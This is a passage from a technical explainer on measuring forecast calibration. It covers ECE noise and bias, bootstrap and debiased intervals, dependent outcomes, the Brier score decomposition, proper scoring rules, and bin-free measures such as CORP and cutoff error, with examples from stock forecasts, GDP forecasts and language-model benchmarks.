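3. Compute ECE from the artificial outcomes, using the same bins.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and find the share of artificial ECEs that are at least as large as the real one.

This works for any set of bins and any version of ECE, and it takes a few lines of code. (The full method also redraws the forecasts, with replacement, in each round.)

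For the running example, about 70% of the artificial values would be 0.035 or higher, and about 5% would be above 0.08. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test gives a similar result, with a p-value of 0.73. So the record is consistent with calibration, but also with a fair amount of miscalibration. If all three probabilities were off by 0.05, the ECE would exceed 0.08 only about one time in five, and if they were off by 0.10, about seven times in ten.

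### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

A confidence interval would show which sizes of calibration error are consistent with the data. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of 200 from the 200 months with replacement, computes its ECE, repeats this many times and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

A bootstrap interval for ECE inherits the bias because the bootstrap treats the observed frequencies as the true ones. In the running example these are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.50, so the chance gaps in the original sample count as real, and each resample adds a second round of noise. The bootstrap values average about 0.055, above the original sample's ECE of 0.035, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.11. The interval excludes zero, although a calibrated forecaster would usually score no better than the economist did.

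*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* shows the same tendency in a larger sample. For a language model with an ECE of 0.103 on 1,000 exam questions, the bootstrap interval was 0.082 to 0.135. It extends 0.032 above the estimate and only 0.021 below, even though an estimate with an upward bias is more likely to be too high than too low. The paper compares models using a test that repeatedly shuffles answers between two models, rather than using these intervals. Under that test, differences as large as those observed would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

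Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, built an interval for the squared calibration error around a debiased estimate. The square of an average whose true value is zero shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but if the true value is not zero, the error in the square shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A single standard formula can't cover both cases, so their method uses the first rate to decide whether the interval should include zero and the second to set the rest of it. It also keeps the interval from going below zero.

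In simulations with 100 cases, the paper's 90% intervals contained the true calibration error about as often as they should. Bootstrap intervals contained it much less often than they should when the true error was small. The choice of interval changed the conclusion for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and other data. The model's estimated error was 4.5%, with a bootstrap interval of 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration. The paper's interval was 0 to 8.3%, which does not.

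Their theory requires forecasts that cover the whole range of possible values, and bins that become narrower while the number of cases in each keeps growing. Forecasts of a negative return meet neither condition well. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can estimate the squared error consistently for every possible forecaster, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. For absolute gaps, *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) constructs large-sample intervals, which also requires handling the sharp corner of the absolute value at zero. For a forecaster who uses only a few probabilities, it is simpler to report an ordinary confidence interval for the observed frequency in each group. In the running example, the frequency of 0.50 among 60 months has a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.63, which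 includes the forecast of 0.45.

### When outcomes depend on each other

Everything so far has assumed independent outcomes, but stocks tend to fall together. Suppose a model forecasts 100 stocks on each of 140 days, for a total of 14,000 forecasts. If the outcomes of any two stocks on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the overall frequency is

1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8

times what it would be with independent outcomes. The 14,000 forecasts therefore carry as much information about the base rate as 14,000/20.8, or about 670, independent ones. Adding more stocks barely helps. However many there are, each day can never count for more than 1/0.2 = 5 independent cases, or 700 in all.

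(The 0.2 is the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes. For normal returns that are negative about half the time, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the returns themselves.)

The effect on ECE also depends on how each day's stocks are spread over the bins. With ten equally filled bins, independent outcomes would give a noise level of 0.011. The noise level rises to 0.018 if each day's 100 forecasts are spread evenly over the bins, and to 0.048 if they all fall in the same bin, as they might when the model responds mainly to market volatility. In that last case, an ECE of 0.05 is close to the noise level, but someone who assumed independence would take it for overwhelming evidence of miscalibration.

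Overlapping periods cause the same problem with a single series. A forecaster who predicts the next five days' return every day reuses most of the data, since successive returns share four of their five days. If daily returns are independent and the forecast hardly changes, 250 such forecasts are equivalent to about 66 independent ones. The forecasts in Zając and Dyrek's Nasdaq-100 test also overlap, since each covers the following four weeks and a new one is made every week. On the same assumptions, its 88 forecasts are equivalent to about 29 independent ones. The difference of 0.10 between the mean forecast and the base rate is then about one standard error, so the model's apparent pessimism could easily be due to chance.

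Forecasts for separate months are less of a problem, even if returns are somewhat correlated over time. If a forecaster already makes full use of past returns, those returns cannot predict the forecast errors.

The simplest remedy for overlapping periods is to keep only every fifth daily forecast, although this discards some information. When the forecasts cover many stocks, an analyst can build the dependence between them into the simulation of a calibrated forecaster. Each day gets one random market shock, and each stock also gets its own shock. A stock's outcome is negative if the combined shock falls below a threshold, which is set so that the probability of a negative outcome equals the forecast. Resampling whole days instead of single forecasts makes a bootstrap reflect the dependence but does not remove its bias.

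### How much of a benchmark's ECE is noise

In December 2025, Nel tested five models on KalshiBench, a benchmark of 300 Kalshi questions. Their ECEs, computed with ten equal-width bins, ranged from 0.120 to 0.395. With ten bins and 300 independent questions, the noise level is at most 0.073, which occurs when the bins are equally filled and the true frequencies are all 0.5. For Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest ECE, the noise level is 0.058, based on the published number of questions and mean forecast in each bin.

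A calibrated model with the same forecasts would therefore be expected to have an ECE almost half as large as the observed 0.120, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The calibrated model's ECE would have a standard deviation of about 0.015, which puts 0.120 about four standard deviations above its expected score. The debiased calculation supports the same conclusion, with a root mean squared gap of 0.140 before the correction and 0.112 after it. Some questions may be related, since they all resolved within 46 days, but Nel limited the sample to two questions from any one series.

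For the other four models, with ECEs of 0.284 or more, noise is a minor concern compared with what the reported probabilities mean. Nel asked for a yes or no answer and the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2-XHigh, an OpenAI model run with extended reasoning, gave a probability below 50% on only one of the 300 questions. If these were probabilities of "yes", the model expected "yes" on nearly every question, which would have been right about 41% of the time. But its answers were right 65% of the time. It had probably reported its confidence in whichever answer it gave, so a confident "no" was scored as a confident "yes". Its ECE of 0.395, the worst of the five, may therefore be a poor measure of its calibration, and a larger sample would not have fixed this.

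Nel also compared each model's Brier score with the score from always forecasting the base rate. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with a score 5.7% lower. The standard error of that improvement, estimated from the same table of bins, is about six percentage points. The 300 questions are therefore enough to show that the model is miscalibrated, but not that its forecasts are better than the base rate.

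## Low calibration error without useful forecasts

The economist in the running example could have had an ECE of exactly zero by forecasting a 0.375 probability of a negative return every month. Returns were negative in 75 of the 200 months, so all the forecasts would fall in one bin, where their mean would equal the observed frequency. The economist's actual forecasts had an ECE of 0.035. The constant forecast scores better, even though it does not distinguish riskier months from safer ones.

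The Brier score ranks them in the opposite order, with 0.2290 for the actual forecasts and 0.2344 for the constant one (lower is better). The constant forecast also has an unfair advantage, because it uses the 0.375 share, which nobody knew in advance.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

In the early 1970s Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who studied rain forecasts with Winkler, showed how the two results fit together. Take all the months with the same forecast f_k, and let o_k be the frequency of negative returns in those months. The outcomes are zeros and ones with an average of o_k, so their variance is o_k(1 − o_k), and the average Brier score in the group is

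(f_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k).

The first term is the squared gap. The second would remain even if the gap were zero. Let ō be the base rate. The variance of all the outcomes together is ō(1 − ō), and it equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between their frequencies, so

Σ (n_k / n) o_k(1 − o_k) = ō(1 − ō) − Σ (n_k / n)(o_k − ō)².

Averaging the group scores and substituting this gives

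Brier score = Σ (n_k / n)(f_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The three terms are miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. Miscalibration is the squared version of ECE. Resolution measures how much the observed frequencies differ between groups of months with different forecasts. Higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for all forecasts of the same months.

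| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.23438 | 0.2344 |
| The economist's | 0.00145 | 0.00683 | 0.23438 | 0.2290 |

The economist loses 0.00145 through miscalibration and gains 0.00683 through resolution. About two-thirds of that gain comes from the 60 months with a forecast of 0.45, half of which had negative returns. ECE measures only miscalibration, so better resolution does not improve a forecaster's ECE.

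Skill is the improvement in a score over always forecasting the base rate. For the Brier score, it equals resolution minus miscalibration, divided by uncertainty, so it is positive only if resolution exceeds miscalibration. The economist's skill is 0.0054/0.2344, or 2.3%.

Resolution is biased upward in small samples, as miscalibration is. If the three forecasts had no relation to returns, chance differences between the groups would still produce an average resolution of 2 × 0.2344/200, or 0.0023. A resolution as high as the economist's would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and the skill of 2.3% has a standard error of about two percentage points. So the economist probably knows something about which months are riskier, but 200 months are not enough to be sure.

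### Forecasts of falling GDP

Since 1968, respondents to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters have estimated the probability that real GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. Lahiri and Wang (2006), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, averaged these estimates across respondents and compared them with actual growth from late 1968 to mid-2004. GDP fell in 20 of those quarters, a base rate of 0.14.

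The forecasts passed a calibration test at all five horizons. The test compares the number of declines in each probability group with the number expected. The agreement was closest for the forecasts made four quarters ahead, but these also had the least skill. In the table, resolution and miscalibration are percentages of the Brier score from always forecasting 0.14.

| Quarter being forecast | Average forecast when GDP fell | Average forecast when it did not | Resolution | Miscalibration | Skill |
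|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.56 | 0.14 | 47% | 12% | 0.36 |
| Next | 0.38 | 0.16 | 25% | 9% | 0.19 |
| Two ahead | 0.26 | 0.17 | 17% | 11% | 0.05 |
| Three ahead | 0.19 | 0.17 | 6% | 5% | −0.002 |
| Four ahead | 0.18 | 0.18 | 8% | 13% | −0.05 |

(Skill differs slightly from resolution minus miscalibration because the last two require grouping the forecasts.)

Four quarters ahead, the average forecast was 0.18 whether or not GDP went on to fall. Forecasters who know little and stay close to the base rate will usually pass a calibration test, because the outcome frequencies in each group will also be close to that rate. The remaining resolution of 8% may be mostly noise, since chance alone would produce about 6% with ten groups and 143 quarters.

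The Brier score can also mislead without a comparison. The four-quarter forecasts scored 0.127, which looks close to a perfect zero, but always forecasting 0.14 would have scored better, at 0.120.

*Evaluating probability forecasts for GDP declines using alternative methodologies* (Lahiri and Wang, 2013), the published version of the study, again finds skill only up to two quarters ahead. It describes these shorter-horizon forecasts as too variable and poorly calibrated, a less favorable assessment than in the earlier version. They were still useful because they distinguished the quarters in which GDP fell from the others.

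### Forecasts of stock returns from company news

The experiment by Dehkordi and colleagues shows the same conflict for stock returns, with a much larger difference in ECE. Their models read news about S&P 500 companies that was available at 9:15 a.m., before the market opened. The researchers masked names, dates and price moves to stop the models from remembering what had happened to a company. Each model gave probabilities for nine sizes of price move over the next five trading days, from a very large fall to a very large rise.

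The researchers combined the nine levels into three regimes (a fall, no move and a rise), with thresholds at half a typical daily move in either direction. They first removed the part of each return that came from the market and the company's sector. They computed top-class ECE with 15 equal-width bins. The test covered 13,748 pre-open events from January to July 2026, each covering one company on one day.

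The table compares the forecasts with the same-day move, from the previous close to that day's close. The models were asked about the five-day move, but their results for it are similar.

| Model | ECE | Brier skill | Rank correlation with returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant model | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Laya-Fin | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Laya | 0.179 | −0.120 | 0.005 |
| drex-v2.0 | 0.204 | −0.120 | 0.044 |
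| d1-ultra | 0.249 | −0.165 | 0.039 |
| span-02 | 0.342 | −0.315 | 0.041 |

The last three are commercial models. Laya-Fin is a version of the open model Laya that the researchers trained on earlier news and returns. They also trained an older language model the same way. It has the lowest ECE in the table, but its outputs were nearly the same for every stock, and the researchers regard its results as uninformative.

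A model can easily achieve an ECE of 0.016 by making nearly constant forecasts close to the base rates. The commercial models were overconfident, and d1-ultra's probabilities for the favored regime were off by about 25 percentage points on average.

Brier skill compares each model with a constant forecast of the regimes' frequencies from July to September 2025. The nearly constant model was 1.5% better than this baseline. Dehkordi and colleagues found that it had learned something about the size of moves but not their direction, and information about size can help distinguish "no move" from the other two regimes. The model's average forecast may also have happened to fit 2026 better than the 2025 frequencies did, which would explain part of the improvement.

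The rank correlation measures how well a model orders the stocks by their moves. For each day, the researchers ranked the stocks by the model's expected move and by the actual move, calculated the correlation between the two rankings, and then averaged over 140 days. A value of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The 0.039 for d1-ultra is small but more than three standard errors above zero, while the nearly constant model's 0.008 could easily be chance. Exaggerating all the expected moves doesn't lower d1-ultra's score, because only their order matters.

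How can a model rank stocks better and still have far worse probabilities? Another of Murphy's formulas, which Lahiri and Wang also use, helps to explain it. For a yes-or-no event,

skill = r² − (r − s_f / s_y)² − (overall bias / s_y)²,

where r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and s_f and s_y are their standard deviations. In the running example r is 0.155, and the three terms are 0.0240 − 0.0001 − 0.0010 = 0.0229, the same skill as before. The first term is the most that a forecaster could gain from a linear rescaling of the probabilities.

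With a correlation of 0.04, that maximum is 0.0016. To reach it, the forecasts need a standard deviation of 0.04 × s_y, or about two percentage points when the event occurs half the time. If their standard deviation is 20 points, skill falls to about −0.13. The published correlations use rankings of stocks, so these figures are only a guide to the sizes involved. A weak signal can therefore improve the Brier score only slightly, and exaggerating it can worsen the score by far more.

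Rescaling partly corrected this exaggeration. The researchers fitted a single temperature of 1.95 to d1-ultra's forecasts from an earlier quarter, which made the test probabilities less extreme and reduced the ECE for the five-day move from 0.260 to 0.155. The rescaling added no information about any stock. It can also increase calibration error. For the nearly constant model, a temperature of 0.97 hardly changed the probabilities but raised the ECE from 0.011 to 0.048. When two regimes are almost equally likely, a tiny adjustment can change which one has the higher probability.

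Choosing by ECE would select a model whose forecasts don't indicate which stocks will rise. Rank correlation would instead favor one of the commercial models, whose probabilities are worse than the base rates. Such a model might suit an investor who only wants to pick the most promising stocks each day, but not one who uses the probabilities to decide how much to bet.

Almost all of d1-ultra's rank correlation with stock returns came from the overnight move, between the previous close and the open. The correlation was 0.074 with this part of the return and −0.001 with the rest of the day, so somebody who bought at the open would have gained nothing measurable from the ranking. Trading before the open starts at 4:00, so some of the overnight move had already happened when the model read the news.

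### Lowering ECE by learning the base rate

Training can greatly reduce ECE even if the forecaster learns little more than how often the event happens. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model that does household tasks in a text-based game. At every step the model gave a probability that it would eventually complete the task, and the training rewarded accurate probabilities. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the version of the reward.

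Before training, the model's average confidence was 0.475, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. This difference of 0.418 accounts for almost the entire ECE. After training, average confidence was between 0.082 and 0.163. Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to learning the base rate, and notes that a constant forecast at the base rate would have an ECE near zero. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but a constant forecast of 0.057 would score 0.054.

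Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, mostly because the model got better at predicting which tasks it would fail. It did not clearly improve at distinguishing successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task.

Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, report an even larger drop in ECE with no gain in information. They asked language models whether news about Nasdaq-100 companies would be followed by a rise or a fall. One method of extracting confidence gave values of 97% to 98%, although the models were right only about half the time. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from about 0.47 to between 0.03 and 0.04 but did not change the order of the forecasts, so an investor who acted on the most confident tenth would have chosen the same stocks before and after.

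Across 18 combinations of model and method, resolution was only 0.07% to 0.4% of uncertainty. Singh and Rezaeimanesh show how tightly this limits any attempt to pick out the good forecasts. If an investor keeps only the most confident share φ of them, accuracy can rise by at most

√(resolution × (1 − φ) / φ).

For the most confident tenth, the maximum gain is between four and nine percentage points, and the actual gain can be much smaller. The same formula applies to the frequency of negative returns in the running example. The economist's highest forecasts cover 30% of the months, so with a resolution of 0.00683, the frequency of negative returns in those months can exceed the base rate by at most 12.6 points, and it actually exceeded it by 12.5.

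### Errors that cancel across market conditions

A constant forecast can also hide errors that matter to an investor. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a negative return at 0.45 every month. Half the months are calm, with negative returns 30% of the time, and half are turbulent, with negative returns 60% of the time. The overall frequency is 45%, so ECE is zero. But the forecast is 15 percentage points too high in calm months and 15 too low in turbulent ones.

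Finer bins cannot reveal these errors because all the forecasts are identical. As in the earlier example with two kinds of month, this forecaster is as well calibrated as one who can tell the two kinds apart and forecasts 0.30 or 0.60, but has a worse Brier score, 0.2475 instead of 0.2250.

The constant forecast's calibration also depends on the mix of months. If turbulent months rose to 80% of the total, 54% of months would have negative returns. The same forecast would then have an ECE of 0.09, even though the probability of a negative return within each kind of month had not changed.

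An analyst can check for this by computing the gaps separately for calm and turbulent months. The months have to be classified using information available when the forecast was made, such as the previous month's volatility. Volatility within the month often rises because the market is falling, so sorting by it would partly sort the months by their outcomes and could make even a perfect forecaster look miscalibrated. Splitting the data also adds noise, about 40% more with two equal groups and the same bins in each.

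When nobody knows which conditions matter, software can search for them. The method in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) starts with the difference between each outcome and its forecast. (The paper's "regimes" are groups of inputs, not categories of outcomes.) A neural network learns to place cases close together if their errors tend to have the same sign, and the method then averages the errors of neighboring cases. A penalty prevents each case from getting its own neighborhood, which would only reproduce the randomness of individual outcomes.

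They first tested this on artificial data in which forecasts were too high in one cluster of cases, too low in another and correct in a third. The errors nearly canceled in the overall reliability diagram, but the method's error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. They then applied the method to 12 language models on four datasets, including medical exam questions and human preferences between two answers. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, a smoothed version of ECE was at least 0.06 higher in the worst group than overall. These groups contained 41% of the test cases on average.

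In other combinations the models were overconfident in much the same way everywhere, so there was little to find. A search like this also needs far more data than a few hundred monthly returns. With a record as short as the economist's, it is more realistic to split the months by one condition chosen in advance.

### Rare regimes

ECE is measured in units of probability, so it tends to be small when the event is rare. If a crash occurs in 2% of months, a forecaster who always gives a probability of zero has an ECE of 0.02. This looks better than the economist's 0.035, even though the forecaster misses every crash. If months are independent, there is about a 9% chance that a ten-year record contains no crashes, in which case this forecaster's ECE would be exactly zero.

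A useful forecaster can have a higher ECE than this. Suppose another forecaster gives warnings in 5% of months, with a crash probability of 0.30, and says 0.03 in the rest. A crash follows 20% of the warnings and about 1% of the other forecasts, so both probabilities are too high. The ECE is

0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.0195 = 0.0235.

By this measure the forecaster is slightly worse than the one who never predicts a crash. But a crash is 19 times as likely after a warning as without one, and the forecaster's Brier skill is 4.3%, compared with −2.0% for always forecasting zero.

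Reports of ECE for a rare regime should therefore include the base rate. An average error of two percentage points is small for an event that happens 40% of the time, but it equals the base rate of this crash. The bigger practical problem is that 200 months would contain only about four crashes, too few to judge either forecaster with much confidence.

### Scores that reward information

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. They gain nothing by moving towards the base rate to look calibrated. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, explain these rules in terms of decisions, where a forecast is good if acting on it leads to low losses.

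Suppose a negative month costs an unprotected investor 1 unit, and protection costs c units per month. The investor buys protection whenever the forecast probability of a negative month is at least c. If c is 0.40, an investor who uses the constant forecast of 0.375 never buys protection and loses 75 units over the 200 months. An investor who uses the economist's forecasts buys protection in the 60 months with a forecast of 0.45. That investor spends 24 units on protection and loses 45 in the unprotected negative months, for a total of 69.

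The Brier score equals twice the investor's average monthly cost above what it would be with perfect foresight, averaged over all prices c from 0 to 1. The economist's better Brier score therefore means lower costs on average across these prices, though not necessarily at each one.

The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave the regime that occurred. In the running example it averages 0.6504 for the economist and 0.6616 for the constant forecast, which gives the economist a log skill of 1.7%. The log score penalizes forecasters much more than the Brier score does when they nearly rule out something that then happens. If a crash occurs, reducing its forecast probability from 0.02 to 0.001 raises the Brier score only from 0.960 to 0.998, but raises the log score from 3.9 to 6.9. A forecast of zero would make the log score infinite. In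 the stock news experiment, the most overconfident model, span-02, had a log skill of −0.410 and a Brier skill of −0.315.

Neither the log score nor the Brier score depends on the order of the regimes. Suppose one forecast for a fall, a flat market and a rise is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and another is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If a fall occurs, both have a log score of 0.69 and a Brier score, summed over the three regimes, of 0.42, even though the second forecast put four times as much probability on a rise, the regime furthest from the outcome.

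The ranked probability score makes this distinction by using cumulative probabilities. It adds up the squared errors for two questions, whether the market fell and whether it either fell or stayed flat. Since a fall answers both with yes, the scores are

(0.5 − 1)² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.26 for the first forecast, and

(0.5 − 1)² + (0.6 − 1)² = 0.41 for the second.

With two regimes there is only one such question, and the ranked score is the ordinary Brier score. The ranked score is also proper, and it suits most investors, for whom mistaking a fall for a flat market is less serious than mistaking it for a rise. It is less suitable for someone who profits from a large move in either direction, because they care mainly about the probability of a flat market.

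### Whether to report calibration at all

Given these alternatives, Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration measures should play no part in judging how good a set of probabilities is. They would choose the system with the better expected score, regardless of calibration. They accept calibration measures only for helping developers find out whether a system needs correcting, and see no practical use for them if nobody can change the system.

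*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. The first always says 50%. The second correctly says 0% or 100% on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining days it says 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. Only the first is perfectly calibrated, but the second is equally or more useful for every decision that depends on rain.

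The two kinds of measure also rank methods differently in practice. *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* (Estienne, Vera and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of language models answering trivia questions. The calibration methods in that study gave the best ECE, but the original probabilities had the best Brier score, because the methods had made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. The 2026 paper recommends choosing the system with the lower Brier score.

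This is good advice for choosing one system to serve many users, but a particular user may have reason to choose differently. If protection costs 0.28, an investor who uses the constant forecast buys it every month, for a total of 56 units. An investor who uses the economist's forecasts goes unprotected in the 40 months with a forecast of 0.25, and the total is 56.8 units. At this price the constant forecast is slightly better, despite its worse Brier score, because the economist's 0.25 was too low.

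Calibration matters even more to users who decide how much to invest from the stated probability. Singh and Rezaeimanesh tested this by making each position larger when a model was more confident. They corrected the confidences and refitted the scale of the positions using data from 2021. In 2022 and 2023, this raised the return after a deduction for risk by 9.2 percentage points a year. More than half of the gain remained when they fitted the correction to randomly shuffled results, so much of it did not depend on information about which forecasts were right. When they adjusted the scale every month to keep risk steady, the gain was only 1.6 points and could have been chance. Wright (2026), in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, also found a benefit: recalibrating forecasts of index futures reduced how often they ran into trading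 limits from 16.0% of cases to 5.1%, although the strategy still lost money.

A single score also doesn't show why forecasts failed. The GDP forecasts made four quarters ahead and d1-ultra's stock forecasts both had negative skill. The GDP forecasts hardly distinguished declines from other quarters, so rescaling could at best make them about as good as forecasting the base rate. Most of d1-ultra's loss came from exaggerating a weak signal, and rescaling can reduce that exaggeration. Separating miscalibration from resolution shows which problem a forecaster has. Ferrer and Ramos recommend that developers make a similar diagnosis by measuring how much recalibration improves the score.

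Calibration seems to have a practical role even when the system cannot change, contrary to their stronger claim, because users can correct the forecasts themselves. If a longer record confirmed that returns are negative in 30% of the months when the economist says 25%, an investor facing a price of 0.28 could buy protection in those months too.

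## Calibration measures that avoid fixed bins

The economist's ECE was 0.035 with ten equal-width bins and 0.015 with five, for the same forecasts and returns. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed many measures that don't depend on manually chosen bin edges. Some derive the groups from the data, while others use no groups and add up the errors in order of forecast or with a set of weights.

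Most calibration measures that avoid fixed bins start from residuals. A month's residual is its outcome (1 for a negative return, 0 otherwise) minus its forecast, so after a forecast of 0.25, a negative return has a residual of +0.75 and any other return has one of −0.25. In the running example, the residuals in the three groups add up to +2, −2 and +3 months, or +0.010, −0.010 and +0.015 when divided by 200. Most of the measures can be calculated without any other data from the economist's record.

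### Letting the data choose the groups

Isotonic regression finds the curve that fits the outcomes best without ever falling as the forecast rises. The standard algorithm has three steps:

1. Give each distinct forecast its own group, and compute the observed frequency in each.
2. If a group has a lower frequency than the group before it, merge the two and compute their joint frequency.
3. Repeat until the frequencies no longer fall anywhere.

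The economist's frequencies of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.50 already rise, so the algorithm merges no groups and the average gap is still 0.035. If returns had been negative in only 28 of the 100 months with a forecast of 0.35, the frequency for that group would have been 0.28, below the previous group's 0.30. The algorithm would then have merged the two groups and given both a frequency of 40/140, or 0.286.

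*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) builds a method called CORP on this algorithm and illustrates it with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger. For one forecasting system, reliability diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins look very different. CORP produces a single diagram because the user doesn't choose the number of bins. For another system, CORP put all forecasts between 17% and 38% into one group, and it rained on 12.5% of those days.

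CORP measures miscalibration as the improvement in the forecaster's score when each forecast is replaced by its value on the isotonic curve. With the Brier score, this is the original score minus the score after replacement. The economist's result is 0.00145, the same as the miscalibration term in Murphy's decomposition, because the isotonic fit merged no groups. The log score or any other proper score can replace the Brier score.

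The CORP curve has the best Brier score of any non-decreasing curve on the same data. Dimitriadis and colleagues present this as a strength, but it also means the curve fits some of the noise. A calibrated forecaster who used the economist's three probabilities could score as much as 0.0033 on average, more than twice the economist's 0.00145. CORP therefore adds bands that show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would stray from the diagonal by chance. A later paper with nearly the same title, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), also shows confidence bands around the curve itself.

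CORP does better than the monotonic sweep, which found no error for the forecaster whose forecasts of 0.42 and 0.48 were the wrong way round. Like the sweep, CORP merges the two groups, but it then compares each forecast with the merged frequency of 0.45. This gives a miscalibration of 0.0027, a quarter below the true squared error of 0.0036. CORP's discrimination term (its version of resolution) is zero, which shows that the forecasts have no value in their stated order.

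### Adding up errors in order of forecast

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, sort the cases by forecast and keep a running total of the residuals, divided by the number of cases:

C_k = (1/n) × Σ (y_j − f_j), where the sum runs over the k lowest forecasts.

For the economist, the total starts at 0, rises to 0.010 after the forecasts of 0.25, returns to 0 after those of 0.35 and ends at 0.015. On a graph of the total, the slope over any stretch is the average gap there, and a calibrated forecaster's line stays roughly flat. Two possible summaries of the line are its largest distance from zero and the difference between its highest and lowest points, both of which are 0.015 here.

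(Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues put equal forecasts in random order. The total then wanders within each group, and its largest value will usually be above 0.015. Reading it only after the last case of each distinct forecast avoids this.)

The total always ends at the overall bias with its sign reversed, so neither summary can be smaller than the bias. Unlike ECE with one bin, they can be larger. For the forecaster with the swapped 0.42 and 0.48, the total rises to 0.03 halfway through and then returns to zero, whereas ten equal-width bins gave an ECE of zero. The summaries still understate this forecaster's average error of 0.06, because the total grows only while the errors keep the same direction. A forecaster whose errors changed direction every percentage point would have a small total and a large ECE.

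The main advantage of these measures is lower noise. Suppose all forecasts are distinct, and let σ = √(Σ f(1 − f))/n be the standard deviation of the final total under perfect calibration. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that in large samples a calibrated forecaster's largest distance averages 1.25σ and the range 1.60σ. For 250 daily forecasts near 0.48, these are 0.040 and 0.051, compared with 0.079 for the noise in ECE with ten equally filled bins. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also like that the measures have nothing to adjust. Analysts who can choose their bins can "fudge results", deliberately or not, which is a problem for a regulator who wants one standard.

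### Testing intervals of forecasts

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, arrive at almost the same measure by thinking about decisions. A doctor rarely cares whether a risk is 73% or 74%, but does care whether it is above the threshold for treatment. Their cutoff calibration error is therefore the largest total error over any interval of forecasts:

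cutoff error = max over intervals I of |E[(Y − f) × 1{f in I}]|,

where 1{f in I} is 1 if the forecast lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. In a sample this equals the range of the running total, so the economist scores 0.015. The interval containing only 0.45 reaches this value, and so does the interval containing all the forecasts.

A calibration measure is testable if a finite sample can estimate it reliably for any forecaster, and actionable if a low value guarantees that users lose little by taking the forecasts at face value. Population ECE is actionable because an investor who trusts the forecasts never loses more than the ECE, compared with making the best possible use of them. But it is not testable when forecasts can take any value, because it depends on the outcome frequency at each exact forecast.

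Cutoff error is testable, since its sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n whatever the forecaster does. It is actionable in a weaker sense. An investor who takes the forecasts at face value loses at most twice the cutoff error compared with the best rule that never reduces protection as the forecast rises. If we treat the economist's record as the whole population, the limit is 0.03 units a month, or 6 units over 200 months. When protection cost 0.28, the investor could have saved 0.8 units by also buying it in the months with a forecast of 0.25, which is well within the 6-unit limit.

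Rossellini and colleagues justify considering only such rules by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20% and 50%. That is persuasive for rain, but a model's signal for stock returns can point the wrong way for years. Some investors would be willing to bet against it, and the guarantee does not cover what they could gain.

In 100 runs of the supporting simulation, they fitted a simple model to 500 cases and made decisions at a threshold of 0.35. The model often had the wrong shape for the true curve. Low ECE and low cutoff error were associated with small losses, but distance to calibration, which has a very different motivation, was only weakly related to the losses.

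### Why population ECE jumps

The motivation for that measure is that a tiny change in forecasts can change ECE a lot. Recall the forecaster who says 0.45 every month, although returns are negative in 30% of calm months and 60% of turbulent ones. The population ECE is zero. If this forecaster instead says 0.449 in calm months and 0.451 in turbulent ones, hardly any investor would act differently, but the ECE rises to 0.149 because the two kinds of month no longer share a forecast and their errors can't cancel.

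Gopalan and Hu give a more extreme case with two kinds of event, one that always happens and one that never does. Forecasting 0.50 for both gives an ECE of zero. Moving each forecast even a tiny amount toward the correct outcome raises ECE to almost 0.50. Fixed bins don't solve the problem. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and ECE is about zero, but with an even number, an edge at 0.50 separates them and ECE is almost 0.50.

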